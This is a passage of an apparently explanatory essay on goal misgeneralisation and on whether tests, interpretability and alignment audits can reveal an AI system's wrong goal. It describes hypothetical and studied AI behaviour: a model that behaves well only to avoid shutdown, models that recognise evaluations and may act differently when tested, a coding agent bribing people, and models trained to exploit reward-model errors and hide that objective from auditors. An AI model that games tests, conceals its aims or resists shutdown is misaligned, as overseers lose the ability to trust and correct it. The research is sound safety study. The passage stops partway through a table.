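Any search is limited to some space of possible situations. The minimax guarantee covers only levels that the game's generator can produce. The paper also assumes that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward on those levels is reliable for the intended goal. Outside small games, each of these conditions can fail.

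Features that never varied in training are hard to list because nothing draws attention to them. Shah and colleagues note that developers often fail to include the relevant variety even in image classification, a much simpler problem than acting in the world. For the scheduling assistant, the missing feature was a pandemic, which is easy to name in hindsight. A proxy may also fail only when two features change together. A team that listed 100 fixed features would have 4,950 pairs to consider, even before considering the values each feature might take. Shah and colleagues add that AI itself may change features that were fixed in training. If a changed condition causes a few AI systems to fail, their failures change the conditions for other systems.

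Testers can't stage every situation that would show which goal a system learned. In another of Shah and colleagues' stories, a company trains an AI system to write software, and the system learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work. For a long time, the best way to achieve this is to write useful code. Later the system becomes able to hack into banks unnoticed and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues say the story is unlikely to happen as written, but it illustrates the problem. To distinguish this goal from the intended one, a company would have to give its system a real opportunity to rob banks undetected, which no company can do. It can only build an imitation and hope that the system treats it as real.

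Even when testers can stage a situation, they may not be able to grade what the system does. If they know about a flaw too subtle for the engineer in the code example to notice, they can easily write a program that contains it. But if nobody on the team can recognise the flaw, they can't tell whether the system passed or provide the correct reward that minimax training needs.

These replies are stronger for systems that act in an open world than for narrow ones. A maze has few features and takes little compute to simulate, so a good search through test cases comes close to showing which goal the system learned.

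### Systems that recognise tests

Shah and colleagues imagine two equally knowledgeable and intelligent systems. A1 does the task as its designers intended, while A2 behaves well throughout training to avoid being shut down. They can't be distinguished by a correct training score, and A2 could defeat any search through its own behaviour.

The same holds for tests that A2 can recognise. A2 acts like A1 whenever it classifies a situation as a test, so choosing better things to test won't help unless the tests also become harder to recognise.

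The thought experiment stipulates that the two systems behave identically, so it proves little about how likely training is to produce A2. But it does turn a general worry into one that researchers can measure, by checking how well current models recognise tests and whether they act on that recognition.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about whether a transcript came from a test. They reported AUROC scores, which give the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested always did best.

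The models may partly be recognising style. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores. Every model they tried rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. They only partly corrected for this in their main results. The models were also judging finished transcripts when asked directly, which is easier than noticing a test unprompted while working on it.

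A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, a probe on at least one layer's activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The models also answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, and a separate model checked the answers for signs of awareness. It found them in at most 6.1% of any model's answers, and in only 0.17% of one model's. Across prompts, the probe results hardly correlated with the signs of awareness in the answers. Models may often recognise a test without saying so. The probes may also have partly detected differences in subject matter, since the ordinary prompts came from real conversations and the test prompts from a benchmark.

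Larger commercial models mention tests more often in some settings. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests rose from 20% to 80% over its training. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being tested. How often models recognise tests depends on the model, the test and whether the model is asked.

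Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by altering directions in its activations associated with awareness of tests. This is evidence that recognising a test affects how some models behave, but not that any model has a hidden goal like A2's. A model can also behave worse in a test because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences, in which case the test exaggerates the danger.

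Testers could still catch A2 if it distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89. When A2 mistakes real use for a test, it only misses an opportunity, but each test it mistakes for real use may expose it. If it made that second mistake in 1% of tests, 100 independent tests that each gave it a reason to misbehave would catch it with a probability of 63%, and 300 would catch it with a probability of 95%. The actual error rate can't be derived from the AUROC alone, and tests written by one team in one style are not independent. Still, testers who can produce many varied and realistic tests have an advantage, at least while A2 recognises tests imperfectly.

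### How much tests can establish

Tests can show that a system has a wrong goal much more easily than they can show that it doesn't. A handful of levels with the coin moved were enough to expose the goal of the agent that ran past it, but no number of levels with the coin at the end would have ruled out a wrong goal. The strength of the evidence from passed tests depends on how likely they were to include a situation where the wrong goal would change the system's behaviour. A developer can estimate that likelihood for a suspected proxy, but has no obvious way to do so for one that nobody has imagined.

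Behavioural tests can still be effective in practice. Researchers discovered all the wrong goals in the game experiments by watching what the agents did, including the one that nobody had designed. This record may make the tests look somewhat better than they are, because it leaves out any wrong goal that no test exposed. Even so, the case for inspection can't rely on a history of inspection finding wrong goals that tests had missed.

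The premise that good behaviour in testing does not show which goal was learned is most persuasive for rare, severe failures. If a proxy goal causes bad behaviour in one conversation out of fifty, users will soon notice it, if testers haven't already, and the developers can usually correct it. A proxy that causes a failure once in ten million conversations, or only when the system has access to something that testers can't safely provide, may go undetected even in very thorough testing. Inspection would be valuable in those cases if a model that had learned the proxy differed internally from one that had learned the intended goal, in a way that someone could recognise on familiar inputs. The underdetermination argument does not guarantee such a recognisable difference.

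## What it means for a goal to be represented inside a network

The third premise is that, before the shift, a network with the intended goal already differs internally from one with a wrong goal, in a way that a person could recognise. A difference in weights alone isn't enough. Whether there is also a recognisable difference depends on what a network's goal consists of, and researchers use the word "goal" for at least three different things.

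One way a network can represent a goal is as an explicit objective, a stored standard that it uses to choose between actions. A chess program's explicit objective is its evaluation function, which scores positions so that the search can select moves. The imaginary flight assistant's was its three weights. To show that a trained network has an explicit objective, investigators would need to find both the standard and the process that applies it, then change only the standard. For example, if they reversed the sign of the assistant's weight on price, it should become as good at finding cheap flights as it had been at finding expensive ones.

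A network can also pursue a target without storing any such standard. In a maze, for example, its middle layers might represent the position of the cheese, and its later layers might turn that position into moves towards it. The preference for cheese would then lie in the network's connections. Evidence for this would be a pattern of activations that moves with the cheese, along with a change in the agent's course to match when investigators move the pattern themselves.

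A network may instead have only tendencies, such as pressing "right" on nearly every screen. Together, these tendencies can make its behaviour look purposeful even though nothing in the network represents a target. This possibility is the hardest to establish because investigators have to show that something is absent. The best evidence would be a complete account of how the network chooses its actions that includes no target. A failed search for a target is weaker evidence, and it provides little support unless the same search succeeds on networks that do have one.

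The case for inspecting internal representations is easiest to defend when a network has an explicit objective, because an inspector who found the objective could see that it was wrong. If the network has only tendencies, the inspector would have to work out how they would combine to produce behaviour in untested conditions.

### Looking for the criterion

*High-level interpretability*, a research proposal on detecting an AI's objectives, defines an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target. The definition covers both a thermostat's stored temperature and a chess program's evaluation function. In an agent that solves mazes without backtracking, the criterion must include the target's current position, because the agent couldn't otherwise tell which path to take.

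An inspector would therefore look for parts of the network that carry a lot of information about something related to the target and that the network uses to choose actions. Even according to the proposal, these two properties are weak criteria. A maze agent's representation of the wall layout, for example, has both, although the walls are not the agent's goal.

The researchers tested the proposal on three networks with the same design. Langosco and colleagues had trained the first with cheese anywhere in the top right 15-by-15 area of the maze, and it reached the cheese fairly consistently wherever the cheese was. They had trained the second with the cheese always in the corner square, and it went to the corner. The third was untrained, with random weights. The researchers used about 1,500 maze images to train probes to read the cheese's position from each layer. In the middle and later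 layers, the probes did better on the cheese-seeking network than on the other two. When the mazes also contained a red gem, which was irrelevant to finding the cheese, the gem's position was about as hard to read from the cheese-seeking network as from the untrained one.

This is some evidence for the third premise, since a network with the intended goal differed recognisably from one with a wrong goal. But the experiment used mazes with cheese in varied places. In the corner-seeking network's own training mazes, the cheese was always in the corner, so a probe could not have shown which of the two the network tracked. Anyone who has mazes that separate the cheese from the corner can also run the agent in them to see which one it goes to.

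The method has other limits, most of which the proposal acknowledges. It can't distinguish an agent that pursues the cheese from one that avoids it, since both need to know where it is. It couldn't detect the goal of going to the top right, because the position of the top right was readable in all the networks. The researchers had no way to locate the machinery that chooses actions, so they assumed it was in the middle or later layers. They also started from a list of objects the agent might be pursuing.

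Probe scores are closer to a measure of how easily a simple classifier can extract information from a layer than to a measure of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. They can't stand in for mutual information because a layer computed from an image never contains more information about the cheese than the image itself does. A high score in the later layers suggests that the network has kept the cheese's position in a convenient form, perhaps because the network uses it, but only an intervention can test whether it does.

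### The cheese in the maze network

Mini and colleagues carried out such interventions on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters (weights) and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. They first ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

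Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. These were the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and walking distances to the cheese from the square where the two routes part. The straight-line distance from that square still helped predict the outcome after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent even if the path around it was long. They conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

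About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test what these channels do, they copied the channels' activations from the network's run on one maze into its run on another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, copying them from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, while copying them from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

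Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move where the routes diverged in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. This gap is good evidence that the channels steer the agent according to the cheese's position. The 40% may understate their influence, because cheese in a different place can still lie along the same route, in which case the move should stay the same. The channels also carry something else that affects behaviour, since the swap changed some moves even when the cheese was in the same place.

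The one activation out of 32,768 that Mini and colleagues raised to redirect the agent was in one of these channels. With the edit, the agent often ignored the real cheese. It was easier to redirect to places near its usual path to the top right corner than to places far from it. To measure the effect, they took the probability p of each correct move along the direct path to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean

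(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 over all the squares when Mini and colleagues edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. An agent with a 0.647 chance of making each correct move would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, and one with a 0.695 chance about 2.6%. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

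They also tried to change how strongly the agent pursued the wrong goal, the top right corner. They recorded how the activations changed when they altered a maze so that its reachable top right point was higher, and added the difference to the activations in other runs. This made the agent more likely to head for the corner. If the difference were the network's representation of the corner as a goal, one would expect subtracting it to make the agent less likely to go there, but it did not. By contrast, subtracting the change that cheese makes to the activations reduced cheese-seeking, but adding it had no effect.

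The representation that Mini and colleagues located most clearly was therefore of the intended goal, but the network still misgeneralised. An inspector who found the 11 channels and confirmed by intervention that they steer the agent could truthfully report that the network represents cheese and moves towards it. Yet the same network failed to reach the cheese in 28.6% of the mazes where it had to choose. Even when a system represents the intended goal, other influences may compete with it, and the inspector would need to know how strong they are and when they override it.

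Mini and colleagues also knew about the failure before they looked inside the network. They chose this network because it misgeneralised, and they built their analysis around the squares where the agent has to choose between the cheese and the corner. Their results show that a trained network can contain a target that steers it, but not that anyone would have discovered the agent's tendency to head for the corner by examining the network on its training mazes.

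### Two wrong goals in one agent

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent that ran past the coin with an actor-critic method, in which an "actor" chooses the moves and a "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, so the critic seems like a good place to look for the agent's goal. If the critic gives a high value to situations with a coin nearby, it seems natural to conclude that the agent's goal is to reach coins.

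Researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated how much a slight change to each part of the image would change the estimate, and found that it was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. An inspector would reasonably have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

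The agent ran through the permeable wall all 114 times, so reaching the wall was not its goal. An agent with that goal would have stopped there or come back. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall instead of the coin, but the actor had learned to move right instead of staying where the critic's estimates were highest. Inspecting only the critic would therefore have suggested a goal that the agent did not pursue.

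Reading the critic would still have given a developer a useful warning. Seeing that the coin made no difference to the value estimates would have been a good reason to delay the release, even with the wrong diagnosis. The opposite error, approving an agent that ignores coins, is more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could misgeneralise even if the critic had learned the correct values, and an inspector who read only the critic would then miss the problem. To identify a system's goal, inspectors have to examine the part that chooses its actions, which is harder to interpret because it outputs actions rather than value estimates.

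### Plans and maps in newer agents

More recent work has found richer structure in the part of the network that chooses actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Planning helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

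Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board from the 32 activations at the matching position: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Across the whole board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately.

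They then tested whether these plans control the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. If g is the set of activations at a square and w is the direction that the probe associates with a particular answer, the intervention replaces g with

g + w

The researchers added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route. For comparison, they also added random directions of similar size, and the results varied widely.

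| Layer | Agent walks the long way | With random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is stronger control than Mini and colleagues had over the maze agent, and the way the agent grows and revises routes resembles a search. If it does search, it must have some way of ranking plans, which would be close to an explicit objective. The probes read the plan but not the standard the agent judges it by. Reading the plan is useful while the agent is running, because it shows where a box is going before the box gets there. It is less useful before a shift, because on a level where the intended goal and the proxy call for the same moves, an agent with either goal would have the same plans.

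Going from reading a goal representation to steering with it is harder in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in text grids. Probes could recover a rough map of the grid from one layer's activations, taken before the model began to reason about its move. The decoded goal was on average less than two squares from the true one, even in 15-by-15 grids. In 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of cells correctly, compared with 75.7% for a more flexible probe.

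Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best moves according to its decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the true grid, 57.9% would have been correct if the map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some mistakes would match an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also matched the true grid slightly more often (86.9%) than they matched the decoded map.

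The interventions, which Arghal and colleagues describe as preliminary, were less successful. They copied in activations from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. Changing one layer at the positions where their probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid, so this result is little help in locating where the model keeps its goal.

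The decoded map would also have missed that the model sometimes went after useless keys. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key, even though the prompt had told it to reach the goal square. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't consistently suppress the association. Their map probes sorted each cell into agent, goal, wall, open space or padding, so an inspector using them could see where the model located the goal square but not that a key might divert it.

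Both experiments used small grids with a known goal. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that work on the internal mechanisms of language-model agents has been limited to toy environments or static settings, and that the mechanisms behind the agents' failures in realistic environments remain largely unknown.

### A policy that people can read

An alternative is to train a system whose whole policy is readable. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) does this with SYMPOL, a method for training decision trees by reinforcement learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input whose answers determine the action.

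The researchers trained a tree on DistShift, a small grid in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal square. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the lava never moved. The tree solved the level every time, but reading it showed that it had essentially learned to avoid lava and follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left. This rule did not depend on where the goal was, so the researchers expected the agent to fail if the layout changed. It did get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Neural networks trained on the same level failed in the same way, but the problem was not apparent from their weights. After retraining with random positions, the new tree checked where the goal was, and the agent could reach it in new layouts.

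This agent had tendencies but no stored goal, and reading its policy still revealed the failure before the shift. The third premise therefore requires only a difference that an inspector can recognise, not a stored goal. An inspector can recognise that a goal is missing if the whole policy is short enough to read. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning.

Few useful systems are that small. On a spacecraft-landing task, SYMPOL's trees scored −57 on average and an ordinary neural network scored 241, although the two were close on most of the other tasks. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a thesis that also presents SYMPOL, Marton (2026) says that tree-based models face significant limitations with complex inputs such as images and text. Fitting a tree to imitate a trained network does not reliably solve this. In the SYMPOL experiments, the imitating trees often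 performed so differently from the networks that an inspector would have been reading a different policy.

The case study also covers a single level, from an environment designed to test for this kind of failure, so the researchers had a good idea of what they might find. It is still the clearest example here of inspection revealing a wrong policy from the training conditions alone.

### The objection that goals are not encoded

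Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that looking for goals inside networks rests on a mistake about what goals are. They hold that to call a system goal-directed is to describe how well a certain kind of model fits it, and that goal-directedness is not an objective property an instrument could detect.

One of their reasons is that different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, so a probe that detects cheese-seeking in one system may not detect it in another. They also argue that a goal depends partly on things outside the agent. A mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, so nothing inside it would correspond to cheese as such. Goals also come in indefinitely many degrees of detail. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry,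 and nobody has a general method for deciding which. They cite research suggesting that mice can keep track of their progress through a task without representing the goal itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then used another classifier to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, neither a linear nor a nonlinear classifier did better than chance. They acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations may explain this, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

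The experiment shows only that this way of reading the weights failed to identify the network's task. The information was there, because a network's weights determine all its outputs, and anyone could identify the task by running the network on points from both tasks and seeing which it sorted correctly. Raw weights are hard to compare across networks because the hidden units have no fixed order. In a network with one layer of ten hidden units, there are 3,628,800 ways to rearrange the units, along with their connections, without changing any output. A classifier that sees only lists of weights has to learn that all these lists describe the same function.

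Activations give different evidence because investigators can identify a unit by what it responds to. Mini and colleagues found which of the 128 channels tracked cheese by moving the cheese and watching the activations. They then intervened on those channels to test whether they affected that network's behaviour, a test that doesn't depend on any other network working in the same way. If many mechanisms can produce the same goal, inspectors may have to start afresh with each system. That would take a lot of work, but the maze and Sokoban results show that inspection is possible, at least in small agents.

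Even when inspectors find an internal pattern that steers an agent, it can be hard to tell which goal the pattern represents. Suppose an intervention shows that an agent follows whatever activates a certain channel in its network, and that cheese activates it in every maze the inspectors have tried. The channel might track cheese, yellow things, or anything that looks unlike a wall. All three descriptions fit what the inspectors have seen, but they lead to different predictions on other inputs. Similarly, an agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line seemed to value yellow, but a later study traced such preferences to the colour channel an agent happened to use. Inspecting internal patterns can therefore leave the same ambiguity as behavioural tests, and inspectors can reduce it only by trying more varied inputs.

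Rajcic and Søgaard take a milder position than their title suggests. They accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. This leaves room for inspection, because a developer only needs to know whether an agent will do something harmful in conditions it may meet, not whether it "really" wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, but they concede that today's simulations may not resemble how people later use these systems. Simulations are also behavioural tests, which a capable system may recognise.

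### When the coin and the wall always coincide

The premise is hardest to defend when training never separates the candidate goals. Suppose a network has seen only levels in which the coin is next to the end wall. The ambiguity lemma from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers such training, but it concerns only policies, not what is inside the agent. It therefore leaves open whether there is already a fact about which of the two, coin or wall, this network pursues.

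A simple model shows how there could be. Let c be 1 if a place contains the coin and 0 otherwise, let w be the same for the wall, and suppose that the agent's attraction to a place is

a·c + b·w

In training, c and w are always equal, so feedback can determine only the sum a + b. If the sum has to be 1, an agent with a = 1 and b = 0 pursues the coin, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 pursues the wall. They behave identically in every training level, but an inspector might already be able to tell them apart by reading a and b. An agent with a = b = ½ is equally attracted to the coin and the wall, much as Brown and Young's maze agents came to value both the colour and the shape of an object they had learned to reach.

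Suppose instead that the network has one detector, which switches on when c + w exceeds some threshold. Any threshold between 0 and 2 works in training. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent will go to a coin without a wall or a wall without a coin, and with 1.5 it will go to neither. The threshold is a real property of the network and determines what the agent will do, but it doesn't make either the coin or the wall what the network was pursuing all along. The real CoinRun agent differed from these examples because it just kept moving right.

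There is thus always a fact about what the network would do if the coin and the wall were in different places, but there may be no fact about which of them is its goal. An inspector would therefore do better to ask what causes the agent's behaviour and under what conditions.

Finding that out from the training levels alone is difficult because the coin and the wall always appear together there, so activations that respond to one also respond to the other. The inspector could trace the connections from the image to the action, as the SYMPOL paper did with its tree, but nobody has done this completely for a network like the maze agent. The inspector could instead erase the coin from an image and see which activations change. But the edited image is already a distinguishing situation, so someone must already have thought of separating the coin from the wall, and in a game it would be quicker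 to let the agent keep playing and watch what it does.

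## Whether auditors can find an unknown objective in a language model

The researchers who looked for cheese inside maze agents began with a list of objects that the agents might be pursuing. The fourth premise, however, assumes that investigators can find a wrong goal without knowing beforehand what to look for. Researchers can test this assumption fairly directly in language models. One group plants an objective of its choosing in a model through training. A second group, who don't know the objective, carries out an alignment audit, a systematic search for objectives that the developers did not intend. The first group can then grade the second group's findings against the planted objective.

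### Fifty-two invented errors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test at Anthropic and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective they planted relates to how developers train chatbots. People can't rate every answer, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its scores as the reward. If the reward model makes systematic errors, a chatbot can learn to exploit them.

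Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors. Their fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes, and lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor. The researchers taught these errors to Claude 3.5 Haiku by training it on 522,670 artificial documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, about a fictional Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. They also trained it not to reveal the objective, since auditors could otherwise have found it by asking.

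They held back the other five errors to test what the model had learned. Two of these were that reward models like poems to end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and that they like Spanish answers to contain a colour word. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models favour them. The model would therefore have reason to adopt the other five only if it had learned to do whatever reward models favour, rather than 47 separate habits. The table shows how often the model exploited an error, as a percentage of its opportunities to do so.

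| Stage of training | The 47 errors | The five held back |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. Reading about the errors hardly changed the model's behaviour, but training on the 47 also raised its use of the five held-back errors. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, the final rate for those five was only 20%, so most of the increase depended on the documents.

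In another test, the researchers showed the model news articles, one of which described a new mistaken preference of reward models, and asked about a different article. The trained model adopted this preference more often when it was attributed to reward models than when it was attributed to another group, such as mathematicians. This evidence is weaker, because the same tendency rose somewhat in models that weren't trained on the documents, and the researchers don't know why.

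A few of the example answers had mistakenly exploited errors that were meant to be held back. A version of the model trained without any example answers still generalised to those errors, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour. Together, the results are good evidence that the model has a general objective, meaning a single aim that explains its behaviour in new situations. But the model pursued that aim inconsistently, ignoring more than half of its opportunities.

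The training rewarded the model for exploiting errors, so this is not strictly goal misgeneralisation. The difference matters little for a test of auditors, who have to find one unstated aim behind a collection of odd behaviours.

### Four teams

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about the objective. Each team had about a day to look for anything concerning. After that, the researchers planned to show the teams the extra verses at the end of poems and ask what caused them and what other behaviours had the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the verses to errors in reward models and list more than 90% of the errors.

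Three teams could use the model's weights and samples of its training data. These included 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which came from the artificial documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only talk to the model. The times below run until a team discovered that the model had learned about the invented errors.

| Access | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
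|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Conversation only | over 14 | over 70 | No |

All three successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the artificial documents. The team without sparse autoencoders never used the model's internals. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer in words that suggested private notes, then let the model continue. Among hundreds of continuations, they noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study, and planned to search the training data for them. Before they did, they found the documents by luck, because the same fictional name, Carlos Mendoza, appeared in two parts of the data.

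The outside team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. They came close at times, as when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the training data, they couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd behaviour separately. The other teams had the data and could see that most of the training conversations looked normal.

These results suggest that access to training data mattered more than access to internals. But with four teams of different sizes and backgrounds, luck may account for much of the difference. Before the game, a colleague with the same access as the fastest team tested a prototype and failed to find the objective in nine hours.

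### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

The fastest success came from one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the sparse autoencoder features active at the final full stop. After almost 200 features, he found one that was most active on training passages about reward model errors. This looked like strong support for the fourth premise, because he had started without knowing the objective and the feature seemed to reveal information that the model would not output.

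Marks and colleagues later found a simpler explanation when they used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to the query. One of the artificial documents ranked 20th among the 4.5 million sequences. The search used a small separate network with no access to the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything hidden in that model. The feature may likewise have responded only to the topic of AI systems behaving badly. In this case, a text search that takes little compute could have replaced the sparse autoencoder.

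The search did worse when the query was an example of the odd behaviour instead of a description of it. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a post that accompanied the paper, explains this with the chocolate omelette. An auditor who searches the training data for the recipe finds other recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include one about reward models' errors.

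To test whether such features influence the answer, Marks and colleagues changed their strength. For a prompt P, an answer C and a feature with its usual strength f, they calculated

effect = log p(C | P, strength (1 + α)f) − log p(C | P, strength (1 − α)f)

where α sets the size of the change. With α = 4, the comparison is between five times the usual strength and minus three times. The table shows where the highest-ranked feature about reward models came among a million features, first by total activity and then by the size of its effect with α = 4.

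| Example given to the model | Rank by activity | Rank by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic number after "gold" | 18 | 63 |
| Chocolate in an omelette | 18 | 5 |
| Exclamation marks in Portuguese | 40 | 16 |
| Extra verse after a poem (held back) | 51 | 8 |
| Colour words in Spanish (held back) | 62 | 30 |
| Compliment in Chinese (held back) | 27 | 3 |

An auditor could read 60 feature descriptions in an afternoon. The same kind of feature appears for behaviours involving subjects as different as chocolate and Chinese compliments, which suggests a common cause. The effects are harder to interpret, because strengthening a feature often made the answer less likely, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers ignored the sign of the effect and chose a large value of α after seeing which settings worked, so they don't know whether the method would transfer to another model.

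These examples also require an auditor to have noticed something odd, but one further analysis did not. Marks and colleagues looked at which features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across 100 ordinary conversations. Of the million features, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of those were about errors of reward models. An auditor who read all 83 could have found the objective without seeing any strange answers. This result comes closest to what the fourth premise requires, but the researchers did not obtain it blind, because they thought of looking at the marker only after they had seen one of the features active there.

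All these autoencoders were trained on data that included the artificial documents, which may have made the relevant features easier to learn. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, but used an autoencoder trained on the ordinary version. The behavioural methods they tried almost never revealed the objective. But one of the 20 strongest features at the assistant's marker was also active when the model exploited errors by quoting a country's population or recommending a film.

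In the ordinary model, that feature is active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry. An auditor who relied on its usual meaning might have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a blind audit and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped in one.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) replaced them in *AuditBench* with an AI investigator that could do so thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, one invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

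They planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that demonstrated it and in others with documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, at two levels of resistance, for a total of 56 models. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always converse with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

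The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool was behavioural. An auxiliary model wrote many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering a user. The next two best tools were also behavioural and used an auxiliary model to write the inputs.

The researchers tried five tools that use the model's internals. One was a sparse autoencoder. Another was the logit lens, which uses the network's final step to translate activations from a middle layer into words. A third used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in plain language. The other two added a direction to the activations to try to make the model more honest or more likely to confess. How much these tools helped on average depended on the audited model.

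| How researchers planted the behaviour | Resistance to confessing | Success with internal tools, against conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lower | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
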